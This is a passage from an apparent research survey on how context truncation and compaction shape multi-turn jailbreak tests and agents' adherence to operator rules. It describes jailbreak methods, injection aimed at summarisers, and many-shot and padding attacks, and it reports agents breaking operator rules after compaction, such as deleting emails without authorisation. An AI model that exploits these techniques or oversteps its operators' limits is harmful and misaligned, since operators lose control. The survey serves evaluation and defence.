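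A more serious reason not to conclude that truncation protects the target is that STAR replaces refusals with neutral stand-ins before they enter the history. The scenes that the researchers cut had therefore already lost most of the text that might have held the target back. What remained mostly served the attack, so it isn't surprising that cutting it lowered compliance. In an ordinary dialogue, some of the dropped messages would be refusals.

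In the insertion test, a history with a refusal in it produced less compliance than the same history without one, which suggests that deleting a refusal makes compliance more likely. Late refusals had more effect than early ones, so software that drops the oldest text first would tend to delete the less effective refusals first.

The result for the last one or two scenes is harder to explain. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle scenes act as noise once the opening is missing. They didn't test that explanation, but the result means that success needn't fall steadily as the limit shrinks. A limit that fits two scenes could make a model look safer than a limit that fits only one.

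### Does a short memory hamper attacks?

Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025) argue in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* that company assistants with access to confidential files are harder to attack when they forget earlier messages. Many multi-turn attacks rely on the model remembering those messages, so if an attacker extends the conversation past a context window of, say, 4,000 tokens, the early clues may drop out. The researchers suggest making sensitive context expire after a few turns.

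They argue this but didn't test it. They also give two reasons to doubt it. The attacker can supply the lost information again, and a defender needs a long memory to notice a slow attack. The weakness is clearer in their own example, where the attacker works out a nine-digit secret code one digit at a time, through questions that each look innocent. The attacker can keep the answers in notes, so the target doesn't need to remember them. If anything, a target that has forgotten the first eight questions is less likely to recognize the purpose of the ninth.

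*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2024) supports the view that attacks with fewer turns succeed less often, but it doesn't show what happens when earlier messages are dropped. GOAT is an automated attacker, and its developers capped every conversation at five turns to fit the 4,096-token window of the smallest target, Llama 2 7B. They expected more success against models with longer windows and found it in limited testing. The cap prevented later turns, but the target kept all the earlier messages.

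Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested forgetting more directly. They took successful attacks of up to five turns, removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. They then looked for the shortest run of final messages that did as well as the original attack.

In 111 successful five-turn attacks from a system called X-Teaming, an average of 51% of the messages, or about 2.6 out of five, were enough for the attack to succeed. In attacks that had taken two turns, the last message alone was enough more than half the time. If the claim about short memory held generally, far more of these shortened attacks should have failed.

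Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker found its later messages with the full history present, so the early turns may have been necessary for discovering them. They also note that repeated replays would give more reliable estimates, since a shortened attack can succeed by luck. On the other hand, their replays remove more than truncation does, because they also drop the target's recent replies. The target wrote the first of those replies with the older messages still in view.

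A second experiment looked at attacks that hadn't succeeded after five turns. Each got up to five more, starting from one of three histories: the whole failed conversation, the conversation up to its most promising turn, or a shortened version that still reached that point. The average gains in success rate, in percentage points, across six target models were:

| History the attack continued from | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
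|---|---|---|
| Whole failed conversation | 8.8 | 14.2 |
| Everything up to the most promising turn | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Shortened version of the same history | 17.4 | 19.2 |

Against GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, X-Teaming succeeded 13.8% of the time in its first five turns. The success rate rose to 22.0% when the attack continued from the full conversation and to 33.9% when it continued from the shortened one, so dropping earlier messages made the target easier to attack.

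A context limit may not have the same effect, because Wei and colleagues chose each cut by checking that the attack still worked with the shortened history. Truncation happens without that check, so it may remove the one message the attack needs, or leave in a refusal that a slightly longer cut would have removed.

A short context window is most likely to hamper an attack that depends on something that exists only in the target's window and that the attacker never repeats. It doesn't hamper the attack when the software removes the operator's rule or a refusal. Attackers can also repair their losses more easily than operators can. An attacker who gets a puzzled reply can explain a forgotten nickname again in one message, but the operator's rule stays missing unless the software sends it again, and nothing in the dialogue prompts anyone to do that. It therefore seems unwise to count a short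 context window as a safeguard.

### When the attacker forgets

The attacker model's input can lose text in the same way, and the likely effect on the outcome is clearer in this case. The attacker's objective is normally near the start of its prompt. If software trims from the start, the attacker may keep writing sensible replies to the recent messages even though its objective is no longer in the prompt. The judge still scores the dialogue against the original objective, so the run counts as a failed attack and the target is credited with resisting it.

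An attacker model may wander off topic because truncation removed earlier messages or because it planned poorly. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) describes how attackers such as Crescendo, which write one turn at a time, drift into irrelevant topics or harmless loops, and attributes this to a lack of planning. To tell the two causes apart, the tester needs a record of what the attacker model actually received at each turn.

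Dropping earlier messages can also erase the attacker's record of what has failed, so it may repeat requests that the target has already refused. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, the design of the attacker's memory accounted for most of the method's advantage, and a small attacker model with a compact record did better than larger models that lacked one.

Forgetting earlier messages could occasionally help an attacker that is stuck on a bad approach. This may be part of why the shortened histories in Wei and colleagues' second experiment worked, since the attacker presumably also continued from the shortened conversation. But forgetting the objective is very unlikely to help an attacker.

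### What the judge and the detector see

A judge that can't see the earlier dialogue can misread an indirect reply. "Yes, the second one, but double the amount" looks harmless on its own but may be harmful as an answer to an earlier question. Without that question, the judge will probably call the reply safe, which lowers the measured attack success rate if the reply is harmful.

Dropping earlier messages can also lead a judge to mark a harmless reply as harmful. For example, a list of tricks that scammers use can look like a manual for scamming if the judge can't see that the user asked how to recognise a scam.

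Some judges, such as the one in Li and colleagues' tests, receive only the original harmful request and the target's reply. They can misread an indirect reply at any turn, even the second. A judge that normally reads the whole dialogue becomes more like them as truncation removes earlier messages, so the scoring standard can shift partway through a dialogue.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* measured how much the amount of history affects a detector, a program that estimates whether a conversation is an attack. This detector reads only the user's messages. It calculates how each piece of text would change the model's internal settings during training, and compares that change with the pattern typical of unsafe requests. It scores the conversation in a sliding window of a fixed number of user messages, and the highest window score becomes the score for the whole conversation.

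The researchers ran the detector on 537 attacks written by people and 2,000 harmless or mostly harmless conversations from real users. They reported the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation. Guessing at random would give an AUC of 0.5.

| User messages scored together | AUC with Llama 3.1 8B | AUC with Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
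| 1 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.59 |

With Llama, the detector did worse when it had more history. With 10% of ordinary conversations flagged by mistake, it caught 51% of the attacks from single messages and 32% from the full history. The researchers think the harmless messages dilute the signal from the few unsafe ones. That explanation doesn't extend to Qwen, where the detector did best with the full history, although no setting was much better than guessing.

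The effect is clearer with a fixed threshold. With Qwen, the detector flagged 83% of the ordinary conversations when it scored single messages and 39% when it scored the full history. The threshold came from Llama, so neither rate measures how well a properly adjusted detector would perform. But the share flagged more than halved even though the conversations, model and threshold stayed the same.

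Unlike a judge, a detector of this kind never receives the target's replies. A one-message window also differs from truncation, because the detector still scores every message in turn, while truncation would remove the early ones entirely. Even so, the results show that the amount of history is part of how the instrument works. Testers should report it for a judge as they would report the judge's scoring instructions.

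Overflow could also have distorted this study's results. No dialogue survived in the 51 Crescendo runs that overflowed on the attacker's side, so the researchers could store only the original objective as a single, openly harmful message. Such a message is much easier to detect than a gradual attack. The researchers excluded these runs from their main results. Including them would have raised the AUC for single messages from 0.50 to 0.59, making a detector that performed at chance appear slightly effective.

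## What changes when earlier messages are replaced by a summary

Compaction, like truncation, removes the original messages from the target's context, but it also adds a language model's summary of the dialogue so far, which neither side wrote.

Most of the evidence on compaction comes from agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. It shows how often a rule disappears from the summary and what the model does afterwards.

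### From trigger to continuation

Compaction usually takes four steps:

1. The software counts the tokens in the history. It starts compaction when ℓ(H) ≥ αL, in the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Here ℓ(H) is the length of the history, L is the context limit and α is a chosen fraction. Agent software typically sets α at 90–95%, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.
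2. It sends the history to a model with an instruction to summarise it. This is often the same model that is doing the task, but it can be a cheaper one.
3. It discards the old messages, though some products keep the most recent ones.
4. It starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

Model B, the wordier of the two invented models, overflowed its context at turn 20 of a planned 30. Suppose the software replaced the first nineteen exchanges with a 600-token summary. That would leave room for nineteen more turns, enough for the attacker to complete all 30. But from turn 20 on, the target's context would contain the 600-token summary instead of the original 29,450 tokens.

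A summary of 600 tokens is realistic. In Wang and colleagues' tests, open models' summaries averaged about 300 to 860 tokens, and their length barely changed when the history grew from 10,000 tokens to 100,000. A longer dialogue therefore loses a larger share of its content.

### Why the task survives and the rule doesn't

Summarising prompts usually cover whatever the model needs to continue the task. Anthropic's default prompt, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, lists the current state, next steps and lessons learned, but doesn't mention rules. Details of the task also recur throughout the history, while a user may state a rule only once. If the summary omits that rule, the model can still continue the task with no obvious sign of a problem.

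*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) adds that summaries tend to lose exact values and exceptions to general rules first. Many safety rules are exceptions, such as "help with email, but never write to anyone outside the company".

A summary can also weaken a rule without removing it. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) distinguishes a rule that is absent from one that still reads like a rule but permits more than the original. For example, a summary might turn "Wait for my approval before sending" into "be careful when sending".

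Summaries can introduce errors too. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reports that an agent can't tell which entries record something that happened and which ones the summarising model inferred. In 29 of the 35 failed runs it analysed, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary. In an adversarial dialogue, a summary could state that the target had agreed to help when it had only discussed the subject, which would help the attacker.

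### What happens when the rule is gone

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this with nine tasks. Each gives an agent a rule, then a long stretch of ordinary work, then a request that would break the rule. For example, the agent is told not to email outsiders, and the user later asks it to send a contract to an external lawyer. The software checks the agent's action directly, so the result doesn't depend on a judge model.

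Seven models were tested in 1,323 episodes across seven conditions. With the full history in context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the pooled violation rate was 30%, based on 189 episodes, or 27 per model. The rate was 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0% for GLM-5.1.

Models that had never received the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time. DeepSeek did so more often after compaction (59%) than without any rule (37%). Chen suggests the summary makes the forbidden request look like a normal pending task. This is plausible, but the gap is only six episodes out of 27.

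Compaction changes everything else in the history too, so these results alone don't prove that the missing rule caused the violations. Chen ran a control with GLM-5.1 to test this. A summary without the rule led to violations 60% of the time, and the same summary with the rule put back led to none. GLM-5.1 also followed the rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so length wasn't the cause at that size. This is strong evidence that the missing rule caused the violations, although it comes from one model and a fairly short history.

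Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, found the same pattern with five models, four of which Chen hadn't tested. Agents broke the operator's limits in none of 100 runs with the full history, none of 100 with a summary that kept the limits, and 87 of 100 with a summary that left them out. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the result shows what can happen when a summary omits them, not how often summaries do so.

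Restoring the rule doesn't always solve the problem. Wang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to go through an inbox of 460 emails and suggest deletions, but to delete nothing until told. The software compacted the history at 100,000 tokens and then sent a message such as "continue" that didn't authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30. When the first message after compaction repeated the rule, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

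The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions followed in 2 of those 25 and in 28 of the other 75, which fits Chen's explanation. The remaining 13 may have another cause. In one session, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, and repeating the rule doesn't undo that change. The 100 sessions come from only 20 summaries, each continued five times, so they aren't independent tests.

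### The summariser matters as much as the target

GLM's perfect score after compaction might suggest that it is an unusually obedient agent. To check, Chen had three models write summaries for themselves and for each other, then measured how often the agent broke a rule:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
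| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good result came largely from its own summaries, since it broke the rule 53% of the time when DeepSeek or Claude wrote them instead. Chen concludes that the summariser drives the failure, but goes too far in ruling out the agent. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent, though each rate is based on only 15 episodes.

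Summary length also has a large effect. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

In an adversarial dialogue, the summariser reads the attacker's messages, so the attacker can try to influence the summary. Chen tested text that told the summariser to leave out the rule. One fixed wording did no better overall than ordinary compaction, with a violation rate of 28% against 30%. But when Chen tried several wordings and kept the best one for each model, the violation rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 65%, compared with 0% for the fixed wording. A target that resists the attacker's instructions directly might therefore still fail if its summariser follows them.

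### Which rules disappear

In Chen's tests, compaction mostly increased violations of rules specific to an organisation, which rose by 50 percentage points on average. Violations of norms that models learn in training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points.

| Rule | Rise in violations after compaction (points) |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
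| No email to outsiders | 62 |
| Spending limit of $100 | 43 |
| Status reports through one channel only | 43 |
| Changes in one server region only | 33 |
| Don't delete production data | 14 |
| Don't read a secret access key | 10 |
| Don't reveal a social security number | 0 |
| Don't switch off security logging | 0 |

Most jailbreak tests use plainly harmful requests, which are closer to the last four rows. Losing a written rule should therefore affect these tests less than it affects tests of an operator's own policies.

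Where the operator puts the rule also matters. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was a stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool.

### How many rules survive

Wang and colleagues put 15 rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini, and checked whether the rules were still there after compaction. On average, only 17% survived. That average includes two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. Without them, it is still only about 23%.

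The averages hide large differences. GPT-5.4-mini kept the following shares of rules with two prompts. One was Anthropic's general prompt. The other was from Pi, an agent program, and has a section for constraints:

| Type of history | Anthropic's prompt | Pi's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Long research task | 26% | 98% |
| Tasks with tools | 54% | 88% |
| Multi-turn chat | 28% | 7% |

Pi's prompt protects rules almost perfectly on a research task but loses nearly all of them in a chat, so a tester who checked only the research task would overestimate it. Chat is the closest of the three to an adversarial dialogue. However, the researchers built each chat history by joining many separate conversations, over a hundred on average in the 100,000-token version. A single coherent attack might be easier to summarise, so the figures for chat may be too pessimistic.

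Summaries are more likely to lose rules that appear near the beginning. When gpt-oss-120b summarised a tool-use history using Pi's prompt, it kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. Wang and colleagues think this is because the summarising instruction comes at the end, closer to the later rules.

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse because each new summary draws on the previous one, and nothing restores a rule once it has been dropped. Salle and colleagues tracked three rules on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild an existing program. The rules forbid the agent to copy the original, use the internet or submit work that isn't its own. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should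 persist.

GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the rise from the first summary to the thirtieth may reflect this difference, because GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often and probably supplied many of the late summaries. But other tests also point to a cumulative loss. Chen's violation rate rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds, and in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) only 36.8% of a conversation's original content remained after three rounds.

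### Why ordinary task scores can miss the loss

Salle and colleagues varied the context length that triggers compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens and found no clear change in the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. But on one benchmark, PaperBench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the shortest length and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

One possible explanation for the stable scores is that the benchmarks fix the goal and keep the agent's work on disk, so after compaction the agent can reread its files and recover most of what it needs. It can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation if the summary leaves that rule out.

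Real coding sessions showed the same difference. The researchers extracted 269 user instructions from 44 sessions and looked for them in the next summary. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

Task scores sometimes drop after compaction, though. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tested compaction on tasks that an agent had solved without it, and even with the best summariser, the agent solved only 68.5% of them. Some of those failures could be due to chance, since an agent that solved a task once might fail on a second try even with its full history.

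On ProgramBench, agents rarely broke a rule even after a summary had dropped it. They did so after 0.6% of the summaries that dropped the rule and 0.3% of those that kept it. The difference rests on 26 violations and could easily be chance, as Salle and colleagues acknowledge. In most runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it first did so before any compaction, so compaction can't explain those first violations.

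This seems to conflict with Chen's 30%, but Chen asked for the forbidden action straight after compaction, while an ordinary programming task may never call for it. Ying and colleagues separately varied whether the summary kept the rule and whether the forbidden action was available. They saw no violations when the action was unavailable, even if the summary had dropped the rule. When the rule was missing and the action was available, agents took the action in 55% of runs. An adversarial user creates that opportunity on purpose, so a lost rule should matter more in a jailbreak test than in ordinary work.

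### Protecting the rules

The simplest remedy is to ask the summariser to keep the rules. Wang and colleagues added this instruction to Anthropic's prompt and tested it on chat histories. The share of rules that survived rose from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% with Qwen3-30B, so most rules were still lost.

Keeping the rules out of the summary works much better. Chen stored them separately and inserted them word for word after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models. The agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rules were part of the full history, so the method didn't make them refuse everything. A similar method in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) mainly helped the smallest of three models.

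Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect rules from the user's messages as the conversation went on. The software then added the list to the summary. Over 90% of rules survived in all three types of history, and the agent's compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96% on a two-choice test, where guessing would score about 50%.

In an adversarial dialogue, the user is the attacker, so a program that collects the user's standing instructions could preserve the attacker's role-play rules as accurately as it would preserve limits set by an honest user. To avoid this, the program would need to distinguish the operator's rules from the user's.

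Chen's method can also fail. A fake operator message cancelling the stored rules raised violations from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rules as the operator's own lowered the rate to 10%. Protecting the rules also doesn't preserve the target's earlier refusals.

### From lost rules to a jailbreak rate

None of these experiments measures how compaction changes the success rate of a multi-turn jailbreak. They mostly test agents doing ordinary work, and Chen's forbidden requests would usually be harmless without the rule against them.

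The closest evidence on harmful requests comes from *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026), which tested requests converted into a compact set of numbers that the model reads in place of the words. Llama 3.1 8B refused 84.0% of the original HarmBench requests but 47.5% of the compressed ones, even though compression largely preserved their meaning. A written summary may not have this effect because it still consists of ordinary words. The tests also used small, older models and single requests.

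A summary could raise or lower the jailbreak rate. It might describe a gradual attack in one plain sentence, such as "the user is trying to obtain instructions for a phishing site", and make the target more suspicious. Or it might list the harmful request under "next steps", as if the target had already accepted it. The effect probably depends on the attack and the summariser, so a tester would have to measure it.

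### What to hold fixed

Testers comparing two targets have to specify which model writes the summaries. If each target summarises its own dialogue, the ASR measures the target and its summariser together, which is the right quantity to estimate for a product that works this way. To compare the targets alone, testers should use the same summariser for all of them.

The summarising prompt and the maximum summary length have to stay the same too, given how much each affected whether rules survived. So does the protected text, which is everything the software carries over word for word. It might include the system prompt, the latest messages or a stored list of rules. With OpenAI's compaction call, it includes all of the attacker's messages.

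The trigger for compaction is harder to equalise. With the same trigger of 160,000 tokens, Salle and colleagues' agents compacted about 28 times per run with GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 times with Claude Opus 4.6 and once with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A tester could instead compact every dialogue after the same turn. This equalises the number of compactions, but each summary then condenses more text if the target is wordy. Either choice is defensible if the tester reports it along with the number of compactions per dialogue.

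Even with these settings fixed, two summaries of the same dialogue can differ, so the tester should produce several for each dialogue. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) shows how to isolate a summary's effect on the next step. It holds the task and the decision point fixed, then samples 24 next actions from the full history and 24 from the summary. In a jailbreak test, the tester could send the same attacker message after each version and compare how often the target complies. The full dialogue must still fit within the target's context limit, so the tester would have to trigger compaction early.

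## Separating the effect of the limit from the effect of length

A model can become less safe over a long dialogue even when the software hasn't deleted or summarised anything. A tester who sees more unsafe replies at turn 40 than at turn 1 therefore doesn't yet know whether the context limit contributed.

### Four things that grow together

As an adversarial dialogue goes on, at least four things increase:

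- The number of turns. Each turn gives the attacker another try and takes the dialogue further from the short exchanges that dominate safety training.
- The number of tokens. In a longer input, the system prompt makes up a smaller share of the text and sits further from the latest message.
- The adversarial content. The attacker's requests pile up, and so do the target's own concessions.
- The closeness to the limit. A model may work less well near the largest input it can take, and past the configured limit the software starts removing text.

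If every message has the same length, these four move in lockstep. For model B, with its limit of 32,000 tokens and overflow at turn 20, they rise like this:

| Turn | Attacker messages so far | Tokens, including the reserve | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,650 | 8% |
| 10 | 10 | 16,600 | 52% |
| 19 | 19 | 30,550 | 95% |

Suppose the unsafe share rises in a straight line from 5% at turn 1 to 50% at turn 19. Every column in the table fits that rise perfectly, so the tester could not determine which one mattered from any statistical analysis of the curve.

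Natural variation in message length does not by itself separate the effect of the limit from the effect of length, because a refusal is usually shorter than a full answer. The dialogues with the most tokens therefore tend to be those in which the target has already complied. Token count would then predict unsafe replies even if length itself had no effect on safety.

Evaluators also need to distinguish the configured limit from the model's own maximum. At turn 19, model B receives the same text under a limit of 32,000 tokens as under 128,000. Unless the software shows the model how much room is left, the configured limit can't affect its replies until the dialogue exceeds that limit. Replies might change earlier, however, if the dialogue nears the model's own maximum.

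### A decline over 51 replies

The longest dialogues in this literature come from *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026). Salmani and Lewis tested three open models from OpenAI, Meta and Google on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the attacker, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

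Depth measures a dialogue's length in messages rather than turns. The opening request is at depth 0, the target's replies are at odd depths, and the attacker's follow-ups are at even depths, so depth 11 is the target's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st.

For the short dialogues, they built ten complete trees for each model and request. In each tree, the target wrote two replies to the opening request, the attacker wrote two follow-ups to each, and both sides kept branching until depth 11, which gives 2,048 paths. Going much deeper this way is impractical because the number of paths doubles with every message, so for the long dialogues they sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and request.

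| Model and request | First reply safe | Sixth reply safe | 51st reply safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Each first-reply rate in the trees is based on only 20 replies, two from each of ten trees, so 85% means 17 out of 20. The later declines are far too large for the small sample to explain.

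The dialogues continued after the first unsafe reply, so if none dropped out, the 51st reply covers the same conversations as the first.

Most of the decline comes early. The safe share falls by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first and sixth replies, then by another 16 to 23 points over the next 45 replies.

Salmani and Lewis say they didn't set out to show that length alone causes the decline, because the turn number, the attacker's accumulated messages and the target's earlier replies all change together. They describe the result as a loss of safety under sustained persistence.

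As the dialogues went on, the classifier labelled more of the attacker's messages safe, while the target's replies kept getting less safe. If the target were reacting only to the latest message, its replies should have become safer. This suggests that earlier turns also affect the replies, but the paper notes that a message that looks safe can still pursue the harmful goal indirectly.

### Did these dialogues overflow?

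The paper doesn't give a configured limit, a truncation policy or any rule for excluding dialogues. It doesn't give message lengths either, but it's easy to work out how long they would have to be to reach a given limit.

Before the 51st reply, the history contains 101 messages, 51 from the user and 50 from the model. The table shows how long these messages would have to be, on average, to fill each of three possible limits. The last column assumes that the user's messages average 100 tokens.

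| Configured limit | Average message length that fills it | Average reply length that fills it |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 79 tokens | 58 tokens |
| 32,000 tokens | 317 tokens | 538 tokens |
| 128,000 tokens | 1,267 tokens | 2,458 tokens |

The system prompt and the room for the next reply would lower these figures slightly.

With a limit of 8,000 tokens, overflow would have been almost unavoidable, since replies only had to average more than 79 tokens, or about 60 words. With 32,000, they would have had to average more than 538 tokens, or about 400 words. That is a normal length for a detailed answer, so overflow would have depended on the model. With 128,000, the average would have had to exceed 1,800 words, which seems unlikely in a chat.

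Llama 3.2 can take 128,000 tokens, but the researchers chose open models partly to run them locally, and local software can default to a limit of about 4,000. It is therefore unclear whether any of these dialogues exceeded the context limit in use.

The early decline is harder to attribute to the limit. Only 11 messages precede the sixth reply, and they would have to average 727 tokens each to fill an 8,000-token window. With a 4,096-token limit, though, an average of 372 tokens would be enough.

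An overflow in the later dialogues would be easy to miss, because the curve would continue past it even though part of the curve would be measured on a shortened dialogue. With 100-token attacker messages, 400-token replies and a limit of 8,000 tokens, the overflow would happen at turn 17, or depth 33.

The attacker's context could have overflowed too, since it is the same model and reads the same conversation. If it lost its objective, its messages would probably become safer, as they did here. That pattern would also appear if the attacker had learned to phrase its messages more subtly, so it isn't evidence of overflow. The configured limit and the token count of each call would show whether the attacker's context overflowed.

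### Harmful examples or just more text?

Good evidence shows that long inputs can weaken a model's safety even when none of the text is cut off. The best-known example is many-shot jailbreaking, an attack from 2024. The attacker fills a single prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the harmful question they want answered. The more exchanges the prompt contains, the more likely the model is to answer that question.

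Because everything arrives in one prompt, the number of turns can't explain the effect. But each extra example adds both harmful content and tokens.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate the effect of prompt length from the effect of the number of examples. They built prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and ended each with one of 50 clearly harmful questions. In one test, they filled prompts of the same length with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. The attack success rate mostly followed the number of tokens, and the number of examples only shifted where parts of the success-rate curve began.

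They then replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, which worked at least as well on the Llama models. On the Llama 3.1 models, essays and even meaningless placeholder text also worked at least as well as the harmful examples.

In these tests, the long, boring padding seems to have helped an attack that was already in the prompt, rather than working as a jailbreak on its own. The prompt began by telling the model that its safety rules were switched off. When it began with an ordinary "helpful chatbot" instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the input came close to its maximum length.

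With question-and-answer examples, success peaked at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again at about 131,000 tokens, the most these models can take. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the final rise was due to the length itself or to the context window being nearly full.

Training also matters. Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones before its developers trained it to follow instructions. Afterwards, it resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones.

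Other evidence again suggests that the effect comes from content. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different group from the author of *Governance Decay*) studied how two small models represent a harmful question internally. As the number of harmful examples grew from 1 to 16, the representation gradually moved from the region typical of harmful questions to the region typical of harmless ones. They argue that each example acts like a small step of harmful training.

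That experiment increased examples and tokens together, so it has the usual problem of not separating the two effects. Their defence is more informative. They added a single example of a refusal after the attacker's question, and the attack success rate fell substantially even though the prompt was longer. This is hard to explain if only the number of tokens matters.

### Padding can raise or lower refusals

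In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that need several tool calls. They placed up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, related encyclopedia articles or other task descriptions.

With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of the drop. The rate fell to about 10% at 200,000 tokens according to the abstract, but halved according to the results section, which would be about 40%.

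Grok's lower refusal rate didn't make it more dangerous in this test, because by 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. The model would look less safe to a tester counting refusals but safer to one counting completed harmful tasks.

Closeness to the advertised limit probably doesn't explain these changes, since 200,000 tokens filled only a fifth of GPT-4.1-nano's 1-million-token window and a tenth of Grok's 2-million-token window. But the actual limits may have been lower than advertised. GPT-5, listed at 400,000 tokens, couldn't handle 200,000 tokens of padding, so Hadeliya and colleagues stopped at 150,000.

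The kind and position of the padding mattered too. GPT-4.1-nano completed harmful tasks most often when the padding was fiction and least often when it was descriptions of other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok performed better when the padding came before the task, which kept the instructions close to the point where the model had to act.

### The system prompt gets further away

The operator's instructions may also have less effect when more text separates them from the attack. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) put text from a 1908 book about horses between a safety prompt and a fixed jailbreak aimed at Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model.

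Without padding, the safety prompt cut the attack success rate by 20.5 percentage points, and a longer prompt summarising Anthropic's constitution for Claude cut it by 43.2 points. This protection shrank as the padding grew, and eventually the model did worse with a safety prompt than with the same padding and no prompt.

The padding also changed the result when there was no system prompt to forget:

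| Harmless padding | Attack success rate without a system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| 8,192 tokens | 47.5% |
| 16,384 tokens | 49.4% |
| 32,768 tokens | 54.1% |
| 65,536 tokens | 64.1% |

A tester would conclude that length makes the model safer if they compared only the first two rows, and less safe if they compared only the first and last.

These figures come from one model and one family of attacks. Lowet and Kurzeja left out their other three attacks because padding changed the results so much, even without a system prompt, that comparisons were hard to interpret.

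One explanation for the system prompt's fading influence is dilution. Rivasseau (2025), in *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models*, points out that a system prompt of fixed length s makes up s/l of a context of length l, a share that shrinks towards zero as the context grows. A 500-token prompt is 20% of a 2,500-token context and 1% of a 50,000-token one. He proposes inserting reminders at regular intervals. A 100-token reminder every 2,000 tokens would keep the operator's share above 5%.

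Rivasseau didn't run any experiments, and how much of the text a passage takes up doesn't measure how much it influences the reply. He does mention that Anthropic tried reminders in long conversations in late 2025, and that users complained because Claude kept returning to its standard personality. This is anecdotal, but consistent with reminders working.

Dilution can't be the only cause, however. A completely diluted safety prompt should have no effect, but in Lowet and Kurzeja's test the model did worse with a safety prompt than without one.

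### Four tests that separate the causes

These studies show what effects length can have, but none of them used a long adversarial chat, so they don't explain the decline in Salmani and Lewis's dialogues. Explaining it requires experiments that change one variable at a time.

Saved dialogues are the best starting point. The tester keeps the history fixed, sends the same final request and samples many replies. With a live attacker, the tester couldn't tell whether a different result came from the change being tested or from the attacker's response to it. The final request also has to make sense on its own.

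#### Harmless padding of the same length

The tester sends the same request after four different histories, all far below the limit:

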